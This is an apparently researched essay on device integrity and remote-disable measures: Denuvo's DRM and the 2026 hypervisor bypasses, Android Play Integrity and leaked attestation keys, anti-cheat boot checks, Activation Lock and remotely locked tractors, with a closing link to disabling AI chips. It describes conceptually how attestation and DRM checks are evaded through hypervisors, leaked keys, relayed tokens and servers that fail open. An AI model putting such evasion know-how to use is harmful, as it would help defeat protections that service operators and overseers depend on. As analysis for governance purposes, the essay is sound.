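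The bypass used a hypervisor, the same kind of program that protected the Xbox 360, but here the PC's owner chooses and installs it. HotHardware explains that the pirates' hypervisor sits between the hardware and the operating system, where it intercepts and changes the data that Denuvo tries to read, so every pirate's PC can pass for one that Denuvo has already approved. Denuvo is an ordinary program running on top of Windows, so it cannot reliably detect what happens beneath Windows. A pirate who releases these bypasses under the name Kirigiri argued that Denuvo would never be able to detect them properly.

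The bypass saved the crackers a great deal of work, because they no longer had to understand the disguised code in each game. But early versions required the people who downloaded the games to turn off most of Windows' low-level security, including Secure Boot, and to give a pirate group's software complete control of the PC. Some well-known distributors of pirated games refused to carry the bypass until a later version worked with Secure Boot on, though users still had to disable other protections.

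Volckmann's figures come from years when pirated copies had no such requirement. Faced with one, some people who would have used an ordinary crack may have bought the game or waited, so his 20% figure could overstate the damage from an early bypass.

Pirates soon used the bypasses on new games. They had Resident Evil Requiem within an hour of its release and Crimson Desert on its release day. DSOGaming reported in April 2026 that people could already play a pirated copy of Pragmata a day before its scheduled release. voices38 was still producing ordinary cracks, which remove the checks and leave Windows' security intact.

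Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo has been cracked in all single-player games it previously protected* reported that, by the pirates' own count, every single-player game with Denuvo had been broken by late April. PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow* notes that the claim left out virtual-reality games. For most of these titles the pirates had a bypass rather than a crack, but that made little difference to anyone willing to install the bypass.

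### A token that expires

Irdeto had promised in late March to strengthen the protection without slowing games down. Around the time of the pirates' announcement, players reported a new online check in three 2K games (NBA 2K25, NBA 2K26 and Marvel's Midnight Suns). VGC's *2K and Denuvo reportedly add mandatory 14-day checks to some games* describes a token that expires after 14 days. The game then won't load until the player goes online to get a new one.

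This should have made the bypass harder. Under the old system, thousands of PCs could imitate a single approved one without Denuvo detecting it, because none of them had to contact its server again. A copy that needs a new token every two weeks has to get it from the server or from someone who has requested one. If thousands of requests came from what looked like the same PC, Denuvo could refuse them all.

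Tom's Hardware went further and called the check "impossible" for the bypass to emulate, because the reply comes from Denuvo's own servers. It said someone could still remove the code that makes the check, but only with a full crack.

That is probably right about producing new tokens, if the server signs them, but the bypass may still be useful. The game on the pirate's PC still checks whether a token has expired and whether it fits the hardware, and the bypass can alter the information the game reads about that PC, possibly including the date. Pirates might therefore be able to keep using one genuine token, or share a new one every two weeks, without imitating the server. Whether either would work depends on details that Denuvo keeps secret.

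By 5 July, about ten weeks after players noticed the 14-day token, the Russian games site PlayGround.ru had reported in *DenuvOwO выпустили обновления гипервизор-взломов для Monster Hunter Stories 3 и NBA 2K26* that the group behind most of the bypasses, DenuvOwO, had updated the one for NBA 2K26. This was the first evidence that pirates had got past the new check.

The report doesn't mention the token, so it's unclear whether DenuvOwO had beaten the version that has it. The update suggests it had, because pirates usually update a bypass to make it work with a newer version of the game. But DenuvOwO may only have improved its bypass for an older version, or 2K may have dropped the requirement by then. Such updates were also routine. PlayGround.ru's *DenuvOwO обновили гипервизор-взломы для Crimson Desert Enhanced* reports that in August the group updated its bypasses for three more games,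 none of them among the three with the 14-day token.

So the token on NBA 2K26 probably held for ten weeks at most, and "impossible" was probably wrong. Confirming this would take a dated report of somebody playing the new version for more than 14 days without contacting Denuvo. The July report doesn't cover NBA 2K25 or Midnight Suns. Those two games and NBA 2K26 are also missing from the list of 26 cracks by voices38 that Denuvo included in a lawsuit that September, though the list includes another 2K game, Mafia: The Old Country.

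The three games were also a poor test of renewals. Pirates had already cracked all of them, so anyone with an earlier cracked version could keep playing it and miss only the later updates. All three had been on sale for more than seven months, and Midnight Suns for more than three years, so by Volckmann's estimates they had almost no revenue left to protect. A better test would be a major new game that used the 14-day token from its first day.

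NBA 2K27 could have been that test, but 2K released it without Denuvo. PlayGround.ru's *Irdeto теряет клиентов* ("Irdeto is losing customers") reported by 27 August that it was the first game in the series without Denuvo in several years. 2K may have decided that the renewals didn't work or annoyed too many customers, or that Denuvo cost too much. It may also have thought that the game's online parts, which pirates can't use without 2K's servers, were protection enough.

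### Denuvo goes to court

Ordinary cracks were also coming faster. Notebookcheck counted six Denuvo games cracked in about a day in early September, five by voices38 and one, Far Cry 5, by someone else.

On 14 September 2026 Denuvo sued voices38 in a federal court in California. Denuvo doesn't own the copyright in the games, so it couldn't sue for ordinary copyright infringement. Instead it used the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans breaking digital locks and lets anyone harmed by a violation sue. Van der Sar's *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* reports that this is thought to be Denuvo's first case against a cracker in a US court. The company asked for damages and, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026), an order against breaking its protection in "any past, present, or future video game".

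Sony knew who George Hotz was when it sued him over the PlayStation 3, but Denuvo knew its defendant only by a Reddit account, a Discord account and seven Steam profiles. Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Asks Court to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Reveals Crypto Transactions* that the company first asked the three platforms directly to identify the user. Valve, which runs Steam, and Reddit refused without a legal order, and Discord didn't reply.

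The court approved legal demands for the information on 16 October, but they produced very little, Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto*. Discord had no email address, phone number or IP address for the account. Reddit raised eleven objections and handed over nothing. Valve supplied records for all seven Steam profiles, but each profile had a different email address, and the billing and login data pointed to several countries. Somebody had deleted one of the profiles on the day the court approved the demands. In November Denuvo asked for another 90 days and planned to investigate email providers, internet providers, a private file-sharing site and cryptocurrency payments.

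The cracker voices38 wrote on Reddit that "everything will continue as normal" after news of Denuvo's lawsuit against them came out, and released cracks for Atomfall in October and Phantom Blade Zero in November.

DenuvOwO disbanded after Denuvo sued voices38, though the lawsuit didn't name DenuvOwO. Accounts that follow game piracy reported the breakup on 27 September, and a member confirmed it. According to TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026), a member cited legal action as a concern. By then the group had released bypasses or updates for more than 60 games (Sobiraj, *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*, 2026).

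The bypasses may continue despite the group's departure. Sobiraj mentions a forum user's guess that each of its releases includes the source code, which would let others take over fairly easily. He also reports that another group, RUNE, can now defeat Denuvo combined with VMProtect.

### The renewal and the lawsuit

The 14-day token and the lawsuit came about four and a half months apart, and the order of events helps to separate their effects.

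| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late April | No unbroken single-player games left; 14-day token appears in three 2K games |
| By 5 July | DenuvOwO updates its bypass for NBA 2K26 |
| Late July | 007 First Light drops Denuvo, two months after launch |
| By 27 August | NBA 2K27 comes out without Denuvo; DenuvOwO is still updating bypasses |
| 5 and 6 September | Six Denuvo games cracked in about a day |
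| 14 September | Denuvo sues voices38 |
| 27 September | DenuvOwO disbands |
| By 4 October | 2K's parent company removes Denuvo from PGA TOUR 2K25 |
| October and November | voices38 releases more cracks |

The lawsuit is by far the most likely reason DenuvOwO closed. The group was still active four months after the 14-day token appeared, it closed 13 days after the lawsuit, and the member's own explanation supports this. A drop in new bypasses after September therefore shouldn't be credited to the token.

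The lawsuit also can't explain why NBA 2K27 launched without Denuvo, since the game came out before the lawsuit. PlayGround.ru's *Take-Two удалила защиту Denuvo из PGA TOUR 2K25* reports that Take-Two later removed Denuvo from PGA TOUR 2K25. This removal is less informative because the game was more than a year and a half old, and publishers often remove Denuvo from games that age.

If the obvious reading of the July report is right, the evidence for the 14-day renewal covers only a short period on three old games, from late April until early July at the latest for NBA 2K26. Even for those weeks, nobody outside the companies can tell how many people bought a game because the token stopped them from pirating it. The lawsuit had a clearer effect. It stopped a group that Denuvo hadn't sued but has so far failed to stop voices38, the person Denuvo did sue, who may have been more confident of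 staying anonymous.

### What paying players objected to

Players complained about Denuvo long before the 14-day token. Some ran into the activation limit on games they had paid for. Others blamed the constant checks for stuttering and lower frame rates, especially on weaker PCs. Denuvo denies that its protection affects performance.

Renewals add problems for people who travel or have unreliable internet. VGC gives the example of the Steam Deck, a handheld PC that people often use away from home. If the game gets a new token only when the old one runs out, as VGC's description suggests, a regular player who leaves on a ten-day trip without internet access has a 10 in 14 chance, about 71%, that the token will expire before they get back. Early renewal would help, as it would with chip licences. If the game fetched a new token every time it started online, a regular player would always leave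 with nearly 14 days left on the token.

Some objections are about what people thought they were buying. Midnight Suns needed only one activation when people bought it in 2022, but more than three years later an update required them to check in every two weeks. TechSpot's *007 First Light drops Denuvo from Steam version* (2026) reports that Denuvo came to that game only days before release, after people had started paying for preorders. In the same week as the 2K reports, PlayStation owners complained that newly bought downloads seemed to need an online check every 30 days, though Sony hadn't confirmed it.

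The most serious complaint is about what happens if Denuvo's servers fail or close. After a permanent shutdown, games with only a one-time activation would keep working on an unchanged PC, but every legitimate copy with the 14-day token would stop within two weeks unless the publisher first released an update removing the check. Older pirated versions that bypass the check would keep working.

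## Services that ask phones and PCs for proof of integrity

Denuvo has to protect a game that runs entirely on the pirate's PC. A bank is in a better position because its servers move the money and the customer's phone only sends instructions. The bank can require an attestation from the phone before carrying out an instruction, and refuse if the attestation is missing or wrong.

Services check the integrity of Android phones mainly through Google's Play Integrity. Apps and games use it for more than 20 billion checks a day, according to Help Net Security's *Google cleans house, bans 80,000 developer accounts from the Play Store*. Google released it in February 2022 to replace SafetyNet, which it introduced in 2017 and shut down in January 2025. Apple's equivalent, App Attest, covers less. *I-HITL* (2026) explains that Apple vouches for the app and the iPhone but not for the operating system,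 so a service must assume the owner hasn't jailbroken the phone.

### From the app's request to the server's decision

A Play Integrity check involves the phone, Google and the company that runs the app. Suppose a customer wants to send money with a banking app:

1. The app makes a short fingerprint of the request, including the amount and the recipient. In an older version of the procedure, the bank's server supplies a nonce instead.
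2. Google's software on the phone collects evidence about the app, the phone and the user's account, and sends it to Google.
3. Google returns a signed and encrypted token that contains its verdicts.
4. The app forwards the token to the bank's server.
5. The bank's server checks that the token is genuine and belongs to this request, reads the verdicts, and decides whether to send the money.

The fingerprint stops anyone from getting a token for a harmless request and using it to approve a payment. Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* gives the usual delay as a few hundred milliseconds, or a few seconds for the older procedure, which reassesses the phone each time.

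Google only assesses the phone, and the bank decides how to respond. The bank might accept the payment, set a lower limit, ask for more proof of identity or refuse. Google recommends a range of responses, partly because attackers find a range harder to imitate than a plain yes or no.

The bank's server has to make the final check of the verdict, because anyone who controls the phone can remove a check made in the app. Google (2017) was already telling developers using SafetyNet to verify results on their own servers.

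### Software signs and hardware keys

Early integrity checks looked for software signs of tampering, such as a program that "roots" the phone, giving its owner full control. A modified operating system can easily hide these signs from any app that looks for them.

Hardware evidence is much harder to fake. Many phones keep a device key in protected hardware that Android can't read. The hardware uses this key to sign a record of how the phone started, including whether the owner has unlocked the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system. A modified version of Android can't change the record or sign a false one.

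Play Integrity summarises the evidence in three labels. Google made them stricter in May 2025, but only for phones with Android 13 or later.

| Label | Android 13 and later | Android 12 and earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | A physical device with hardware attestation; a modified system can pass | Basic system checks |
| Device | Hardware proof of a locked bootloader and a certified system | Hardware evidence if available, otherwise software signs |
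| Strong | The same proof, plus a security update within the past year | Hardware evidence, but no recent update |

The fallback to software signs was a serious weakness because a modified phone with working security hardware could report having none, and Google would then judge it on evidence that its owner could fake. Google couldn't drop the fallback without failing honest people whose phones lacked the hardware.

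Some very old phones also produce attestations that look hardware-backed but aren't. According to Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, these phones sign with a key published in Android's source code. Anyone can use that key, but its certificates don't lead back to Google's root certificate.

### How apps have used the checks

*SafetyNOT* (Ibrahim, Imran and Bianchi, 2021) examined 163,773 Android apps and found 62 that called SafetyNet when tested. Of those, 32 (51.6%) checked the result on the phone. None of the 62 used SafetyNet entirely correctly.

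The apps that did involve a server made other mistakes. Some sent the server only the word "true" or "false" from Google's reply and left out the signature, so an attacker could change one to the other. Eleven apps took the nonce from the phone instead of the server, which allowed replay. Another 14 ran the check only when the user first opened the app, so an owner could open it on an unmodified phone and then modify the phone.

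The researchers then tried to bypass SafetyNet in 19 apps whose behaviour depended on its result, and succeeded in 16. They didn't need to break SafetyNet itself or forge anything from Google.

Many of the developers had probably copied the mistake of verifying the result on the phone. Ten of the apps, all for restaurants, used the same outside library, which had no access to their servers and so couldn't have checked anything there. Sample apps from Google and others also verified the result on the phone, despite Google's written advice.

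The 51.6% figure probably overstates the problem among banks. The test opened each app and tapped around for about ten seconds without logging in, so it missed any app that called SafetyNet only after login or before a payment. Those apps are the most likely to have a server with something worth protecting.

The best measurement of Play Integrity is in MacDonald and Herwig (2026). *AttestLens* searched 125,421 apps, downloaded in April 2025, for traces of either system. About 90% had neither. It found code that calls Play Integrity in 6,281 apps, but much of that code came from outside libraries, such as Google's login service, so the apps' developers may not have chosen to use it. The study didn't measure where the apps made their decisions, so we can't tell whether the share that decide on the phone has fallen since 2021.

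MacDonald and Herwig found traces of an attestation system in 1,326 of the 12,847 banking apps. About three quarters of those had only SafetyNet, which Google had switched off three months earlier. They infer that these apps either never relied on SafetyNet for anything important or allow access when it doesn't respond. Government apps were even slower to replace it. Only nine had moved from SafetyNet to Play Integrity, while 90 still contained only SafetyNet.

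### Keys leaked from other phones

If the app's server makes the decision and requires hardware evidence, the owner of a modified phone needs a signature from a device key that Google trusts. The easiest way to get one has been to use a key leaked from somebody else's phone.

Google's rules made such leaks more damaging because manufacturers had to install the same attestation key on a whole batch of phones. The keys were shared to protect privacy, since apps could use a permanent key unique to each phone to track people. Google (2019) explains that it supplied these batch keys and required manufacturers to install one in every phone made with Android 8 or later.

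A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* describes how the keys leaked. Manufacturers often delivered a key to the phone in a file called a keybox. They were supposed to encrypt the file so that only that phone's secure hardware could open it, but some used unencrypted files meant for testing, which Google forbids on phones for sale. Anyone who found such a file could copy the key to other phones without the kind of laboratory equipment researchers have used to extract attestation keys from server processors.

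With a leaked key, a modified phone can pass for an unmodified one until Google revokes the key. People used the same idea when they copied one Xbox 360's identity into another, but a copied identity cost about as much as a working console, whereas a leaked phone key is a file that thousands of people can share.

A-SIT Plus, which makes software for verifying attestations, thinks the main users of leaked keys are people who modify their own phones, because criminals who want to spread a fake banking app would need a steady supply of working keys, and tricking customers is cheaper. Licel, another security firm, disagrees and warns in *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (2026) that attackers use leaked keys to get past banks' online identity checks. Both firms sell services in this area, and neither gives figures for how often such fraud happens.

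### How quickly Google revokes a leaked key

Google publishes a list of revoked keys, which servers should consult at every check. Google says in its documentation that it will typically add a leaked key to the list "within several days of discovery". This is a stated policy, not a measurement of how long revocation takes, and it allows for delays when a revocation would affect many people.

Other estimates are rough. A-SIT Plus relays hobbyists' reports that openly sold keys last from "days to a couple of weeks". In an advertisement for a service that finds abused keys, Licel claims to spot them two months before others do, on average, which suggests that some stay in use for at least that long.

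These figures could all be right, because Google counts its few days from when it discovers the leak. Thousands of phones using one key on the same day are easy to notice, but a key used by only a few careful people may last much longer. Some sellers offer "VIP" keys that supposedly work for months or years, though A-SIT Plus says many offers of keys are scams. An owner needs 26 keys a year if each lasts two weeks, but only six if each lasts two months.

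Revocation also hurts people who have done nothing wrong, because when Google revokes a batch key, every phone with that key starts to fail the check. Microsoft could ban one Xbox 360 without affecting any other, but Google has to weigh stopping a few cheaters against the harm to everyone else who bought a phone from the same batch.

### Keys that expire

Google's longer-term answer was to stop putting shared secrets into phones at the factory. *Upgrading Android Attestation* (Bires, 2022) describes the replacement, Remote Key Provisioning. Each phone creates its own secret key, which never leaves the protected hardware, and the manufacturer sends Google only the matching public key. Once the phone is online, it creates more keys for signing attestations and requests certificates for them from Google. The certificates generally last for up to two months, after which the phone has to request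 new ones.

A phone's identity certificate expires and must be renewed. If Google learns that a type of phone has a security flaw, it can withhold new certificates until the owner installs a fix. A phone that renews only at expiry would still have a valid certificate for about another month on average. Google can also revoke a single phone's key without affecting the rest of the batch. Owners keep some privacy because each app sees a different key.

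The change has taken much longer than Google planned. Bires expected it to be compulsory with Android 13, but according to Google's current documentation, only phones that launch with Android 16 must use it exclusively. Older phones with factory keys can't switch.

In 2026 Google also introduced a new root certificate. Since 10 April, phones that get their keys remotely have used only the new root, while phones with factory keys stay on the old one. Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?* advises services to keep trusting both indefinitely. As long as they do, a leaked factory key remains useful until somebody revokes it. A bank could reject the old root, but that would lock out every customer with an older phone.

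### The stricter verdicts of 2025

Google (2024) announced the stricter labels in December and promised to change its verdicts when it saw evidence of leaked keys or suspiciously heavy use. Since May 2025, a phone with Android 13 or later has needed hardware evidence for every label.

Google estimated that this would remove the middle label from only about 0.4% of phones, because it already used hardware evidence for most of them. The new rule on security updates had a much larger effect, cutting the number of "strong" results by about 14.5%, according to Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*. Most of the phones that lost the "strong" result presumably belonged to ordinary people who hadn't received an update for a year, often because the manufacturer no longer made any.

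The new rules ended the software fallback on newer phones, so anyone with a modified one needed a working key. The rules didn't block leaked keys that Google hadn't yet found.

### Secure Boot and security chips in PC games

Makers of online PC games want similar proof, mainly because of cheating. In 2025 Electronic Arts required Secure Boot for Battlefield 6, and Activision required Secure Boot and a Trusted Platform Module for Call of Duty: Black Ops 7. Riot Games had required both for Valorant on Windows 11 since 2021.

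Secure Boot makes it harder for a cheat to start before Windows and hide underneath the game's anti-cheat program, as the Denuvo bypass hides underneath Windows. But Secure Boot is a local check, so a cheat that already controls the PC could falsely report that it is on. The security chip helps because it can attest to what ran at start-up, which lets the publisher's server decide whether to trust the PC.

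The publishers' own figures are hard to interpret. During Battlefield 6's public test in August 2025, EA announced that its anti-cheat system had blocked 330,000 attempts to cheat or tamper with it in about two days. Over roughly the same time, players reported about 104,000 suspected cheaters. One person can make many attempts, and players sometimes report opponents who are merely good, so neither number measures how many cheats got through. EA itself said that Secure Boot was not a complete solution. After its own test that autumn, Activision reported that it had stopped 97% of cheaters within 30 minutes of their first login, but it could count only the cheaters it had found.

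Cheat prices are a better guide, since sellers have no reason to make a publisher's protection look good. In *Anti-Cheat: Attacks and the Effectiveness of Client-Side Defences* (2024), Sam Collins and colleagues at the University of Birmingham found that cheats cost more for better-protected games. This fits the idea that stronger protection makes a cheat harder to build and maintain, though players of some games may also be willing to pay more. The study came out before the 2025 requirements and rated each game's defences as a whole, so it can't show what Secure Boot or a security chip adds.

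### People with other operating systems

The main objection to these checks is that they reject some phones that may be safer than the ones they accept. It comes most often from the GrapheneOS project, which makes a privacy-focused version of Android. GrapheneOS runs with a locked bootloader, but Google hasn't certified it, so it gets only the basic label.

This shuts its users out of a growing number of services. They can't tap to pay in shops with Google Wallet. Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026) reports that some users could no longer control their cars with Volkswagen's app. *Wero payments and Play Integrity checks in the Dutch ASN Bank app* (2026) describes customers who could still see their accounts but, from mid-October, often couldn't pay through Wero, a European payment service.

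GrapheneOS calls Google's test "phony" because it accepts phones that haven't had a security update in more than ten years. Keverenge (2026), in *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives*, confirms the main point, that even the strong label requires no recent update on Android 12 or older. GrapheneOS made a similar complaint about the finance app Revolut, which cited security when it blocked GrapheneOS but still supported Android 9, released in 2018 (Horne, 2026, *GrapheneOS isn't pulling any punches in its beef with Revolut*).

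Developers choose whether to use Play Integrity's labels and what to do about them, so Google replies that Play Integrity doesn't block anyone. But Google decides which systems can get the middle label, and it makes the same choice as those developers for its own Wallet.

The companies that use the labels mostly say they can't vouch for systems they don't know. Volkswagen told customers that its app depends on certified Android standards. In replies that customers posted, ASN said alternative systems skip or replace Android's built-in protections. According to *荷蘭 ASN Bank 的 Wero 付款與 Play Integrity 檢查* (2026), a longer Chinese version of the ASN report, the operator of Wero gave a more technical reason. It said hardware attestation alone proves where a key is stored but not whether the app and operating system are intact, whereas Play Integrity covers all of these in one token.

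That seems to be only partly right. Google's documentation says that hardware attestation describes the phone's state at startup, and A-SIT Plus recommends using it to check the app's identity as well. A bank could therefore verify the hardware evidence itself and accept other systems, including GrapheneOS, but it would have to maintain its own list of acceptable systems and deal with revoked keys to serve a small number of customers. Few developers do this. *KeyDroid* (2025) found that apps request hardware attestation for just 0.98% of the keys they create.

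The objection is stronger when a government runs the service, because citizens can't switch providers as easily as bank customers can. The Android app for the European Union's digital identity wallet uses Play Integrity, and people complained in February 2025 that this kept them from their official documents. A critic made the same case against the EU's age-verification app in *Do not add Google Play Integrity integration*.

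### Why staying offline doesn't help

The owner of a modified Xbox 360 can still play its games offline, but the owner of a modified phone can't send money offline, because the transfer happens on the bank's server. Online matches in Battlefield 6 also depend on a server. To use either service, an attacker has to connect to the server and pass its integrity check.

A phone's owner could block only the check, keeping the phone connected to the bank while preventing Google's software from answering. This works if the bank's server fails open, meaning that it accepts the phone when the check doesn't complete. Ibrahim and colleagues found that 20 of the 62 apps they studied didn't handle SafetyNet errors properly, so an attacker might get past the check just by causing an error.

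Services have a reason to tolerate errors, because Google's Play Integrity system sometimes fails. Google's status page lists three incidents in 2026, the latest on 1 September. The longest began on 23 June and lasted more than 15 days, and affected users saw error messages and long delays. During that time, a bank that refused every customer without a fresh verdict would have turned away honest customers.

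If the server does require an answer, the attacker cannot forge Google's signature or change the decision. The attacker must instead use the identity of a phone that Google accepts, either by copying its key or by relaying the request to the phone itself. Remote Key Provisioning should largely prevent copying, but not relaying. Google warns that large-scale abusers already collect valid results from real phones and pass them to automated programs running elsewhere.

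Google's defence against relaying is to look for phones that supply integrity tokens too often. An app's server can check how many tokens the app has requested on a phone in the past hour. It can also have Google store up to three yes-or-no facts about the phone, such as whether it has been involved in serious abuse, and these survive a factory reset. A fraudster who needs a thousand accounts must therefore spread the work across many real phones and replace those that services flag. Someone who only wants a banking app to work on one modified phone needs far fewer tokens, and a second, unmodified phone could supply them without attracting attention.

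## Remote disabling of stolen or diverted equipment

A bank can refuse to deal with a modified phone because the bank controls the money. A phone thief usually wants the phone itself, so the maker has to make it worthless remotely. A government trying to disable a smuggled AI chip would face much the same problem as the phone maker.

Companies have tried remotely disabling stolen iPhones, farm machines that Russian troops took from a Ukrainian dealer, and satellite terminals that Russia's army was using in Ukraine. These are case reports in which nobody compared the locked equipment with a matching set that had no lock, so anything else that changed at the same time may explain part of the result.

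### Why erasing a stolen iPhone doesn't unlock it

Apple introduced Activation Lock in September 2013. Before then, a thief could erase a stolen iPhone and sell it as an ordinary used one. With the lock on, Apple's server keeps a record linking the phone to its owner's account, and erasing the phone doesn't delete that record.

Apple's *Activation Lock security* describes what happens when somebody sets up the erased phone:

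1. After the user picks a Wi-Fi network, the phone asks an Apple server for an activation certificate.
2. If the phone is locked, it asks for the account details of the person who turned on the lock.
3. Setup goes no further until the phone has a valid certificate.

Without those details, the thief is left with a phone that displays "iPhone Locked to Owner". Staying offline doesn't help, because a phone that can't reach the server can't finish setup either. The lock works similarly on recent Macs, and a locked Mac won't start its operating system.

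The phone must be activated once, and again each time somebody erases it. This requirement doesn't disable a phone that is already set up, but few buyers want one that is still signed in to a stranger's account. Companies that manage their employees' phones hold bypass codes that can clear the activation lock, so they must keep those codes secret too.

### Phone thefts before and after the lock

Prosecutors and police published two sets of figures, in June 2014 and February 2015. MacRumors' *iOS 7's Activation Lock Feature Helping Reduce iPhone Theft* (2014) reports the June figures. Fortune (2015) reports the February figures for iPhones, and SC Media's *Smartphone thefts decline following introduction of “kill switch”* reports the February figures for all mobile phones.

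| City | Offences counted | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | iPhone robberies | From the lock's release to mid-2014 | −38% |
| London | iPhone robberies | From the lock's release to mid-2014 | −24% |
| New York | iPhone robberies | January to May 2014, against a year earlier | −19% |
| New York | iPhone grand larcenies (more serious thefts) | January to May 2014, against a year earlier | −29% |
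| San Francisco | Stolen iPhones | 12 months after September 2013 | −40% |
| New York | Stolen iPhones | 12 months after September 2013 | −25% |
| San Francisco | Robberies of any mobile phone | January 2013 to December 2014 | −27% |
| New York | Robberies of any mobile phone | January 2013 to December 2014 | −16% |
| London | Thefts of any mobile phone, monthly average | Since September 2013 | −50% |

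In both American cities, iPhone thefts fell more than phone robberies overall. We'd expect this if the lock worked, because most other phones had no similar lock in the first year.

It is also what we'd expect if thieves moved on to other phones. Sullivan reported in *Samsung phone thefts soar 51 percent (and Apple’s ‘kill-switch’ is blamed)* that thefts of Samsung phones in New York had risen 51% while iPhone thefts had fallen 17%. WBUR's *iPhone Kill Switch Reducing Theft* (2014) quotes New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, as suggesting that criminals had "learned to target devices without available kill switches".

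How much the rise in Samsung thefts offset the fall in iPhone thefts depends on how many Samsung phones thieves had been stealing before. If they had been stealing one Samsung phone for every three iPhones, a 51% rise in Samsung thefts would have completely cancelled a 17% fall in iPhone thefts. The shift seems to have been only partial, since later figures show that robberies of all phones in New York still fell by 16%. But that figure leaves out thefts without force, and it covers a period that starts more than eight months before Apple released the lock.

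Other things may also have reduced thefts. Crime was already falling in some of these cities. The Mayor of London's *London and New York reaffirm their global crime fighting partnership* (2015) reports that in 2014 both cities had their lowest homicide figures since the 1960s, which phone locks can't have done much to cause. Identity Week quotes an editorial that also credited the iPhone's new fingerprint reader with reducing thefts.

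The lock also wasn't on by default until September 2014, according to PYMNTS, so the 12-month falls of 40% and 25% happened while owners had to turn it on themselves. Thieves couldn't easily tell which phones had it on, and the risk of getting a locked one may have lowered the price of every stolen iPhone. But too few people may have used the lock for it to explain falls that large.

The London figure is the hardest to credit to Apple alone. Reported iPhone robberies there were down 24% by mid-2014, so a halving of all phone thefts must have had other causes too, even allowing for the kill switches that other companies were starting to add. The officials who published these figures were campaigning for laws requiring kill switches, which gave them a reason to emphasize the lock's role.

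### Reset software, parts and passwords

Activation Lock did not end phone theft. London's Metropolitan Police recorded 81,439 phone thefts and robberies in 2024, eleven years after Apple released the lock.

This is partly because thieves had found a way past the lock. 9to5Mac reported in June 2026 that they had been using illicit software to reset stolen iPhones, which they could then sell abroad as if new. It isn't clear when this software first appeared or how it worked. Apple told the police that it had "cracked" the problem, partly with data from the force. If that's right, Apple repaired a broken lock on phones it had already sold, as Microsoft did with the Xbox 360.

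Under the arrangement, the Metropolitan Police give Apple the identifying numbers of stolen phones so that both can see whether the phones come back into use. IBTimes UK's *Apple Kill Switch Makes Stolen iPhones Unsellable Worldwide* (2026) reports that reactivations fell by about 60%. Reactivations are a more direct measure of the lock than thefts, which depend on many other things, but the article doesn't give the share of phones that thieves could reactivate before the fall.

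Suppose, as a made-up example, that a stolen phone sells for £300 if somebody can reactivate it and £60 for parts if not, and that thieves used to reactivate half of them. The average stolen phone would then have sold for £180. After a 60% fall in reactivations, only one phone in five would sell for £300, and the average would drop by 40%, to £108. A thief would still make that much for a few seconds' work. Even if Apple blocked every reactivation, a thief could sell each phone for £60 in parts.

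Phone thefts in London were already falling before Apple strengthened its theft protection early in 2026. The Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026) gives 71,867 offences for 2025, about 12% fewer than in 2024. From January to August 2026, London recorded 39,793 offences, 19% fewer than in the same months of 2025. The decline sped up after Apple's change, which is consistent with the change having helped.

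The police had meanwhile started using drones, fast electric bikes and live facial recognition, and in September 2026 they arrested more than 700 people. The pattern within London suggests that this policing mattered a good deal. According to Hello Rayo's *Met team up with Apple and launch special operation*, offences in the first five months of 2026 fell 20.6% across the city but 45.8% in Westminster, the tourist centre. Apple changed its phones worldwide, so a stronger lock can't easily explain why offences fell more than twice as much in Westminster as in the city as a whole.

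Thieves have also adapted. Officers recovered six phones from one suspect wrapped in foil, which blocks signals and makes a phone harder to track. Foil doesn't defeat Activation Lock, because Apple's server applies it later, when somebody tries to set the phone up. Thieves therefore need either a buyer who will accept a locked phone or the owner's help to unlock it. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, describes middlemen who unlock stolen phones or break them up for parts. The police also say that criminals increasingly contact victims on another device, posing as a trusted organisation, to get the password, and that some use threats.

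Someone with a stolen password can get past the lock without a technical attack, because Apple's server receives the correct details and issues a genuine certificate. Apple has tried to make some of this harder with Stolen Device Protection, which requires the owner's face or fingerprint for certain changes when the phone is away from familiar places. TechRadar reports that Apple turned it on by default in iOS 26.4. The feature can't help an owner who has been persuaded to remove the lock.

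The Metropolitan Police have asked the government for a law requiring phone companies to publish how many stolen devices come back into use. Such figures for both iPhones and Android phones would show whether thieves are switching brands again, as they seem to have done in New York in 2014.

### The tractors from Melitopol

In March 2022, Russian forces captured Melitopol, a city in southern Ukraine. According to CNN, Russian troops took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from Agrotek, a John Deere dealership there, and moved them more than 700 miles to Chechnya. The machines included combine harvesters worth $300,000 each. The thieves then found that someone had locked the machines remotely.

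Almost everything known about the lock comes from one Ukrainian businessman in the area, whom Fylyppov and Lister quoted without naming in the original CNN report, *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*. Other outlets, including DW and the trade magazine Farm Equipment, repeated the account and credited it to CNN, so their articles don't independently confirm it.

Farmers Weekly's *Farm machinery stolen by Russian troops remotely disabled* describes a video of tractors and combines on flatbed trailers. The video is separate evidence of the theft, but it can't show whether the machines would start. Accounts differ on how many machines the lock affected. Fylyppov and Lister wrote that the thieves couldn't use any of them, whereas Reichenberger (2022), in *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted*, wrote that the dealer had disabled only some.

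The machines reported their positions as they travelled, and the dealer last tracked them to the village of Zakhan Yurt. A GPS receiver can calculate its position but can't transmit it, so the machines must also have had a working data connection on the way. The command to lock them presumably used the same connection. If the thieves had cut it before leaving Melitopol, the machines might still have worked. Petrie objects to relying on "off" signals for AI chips for the same reason.

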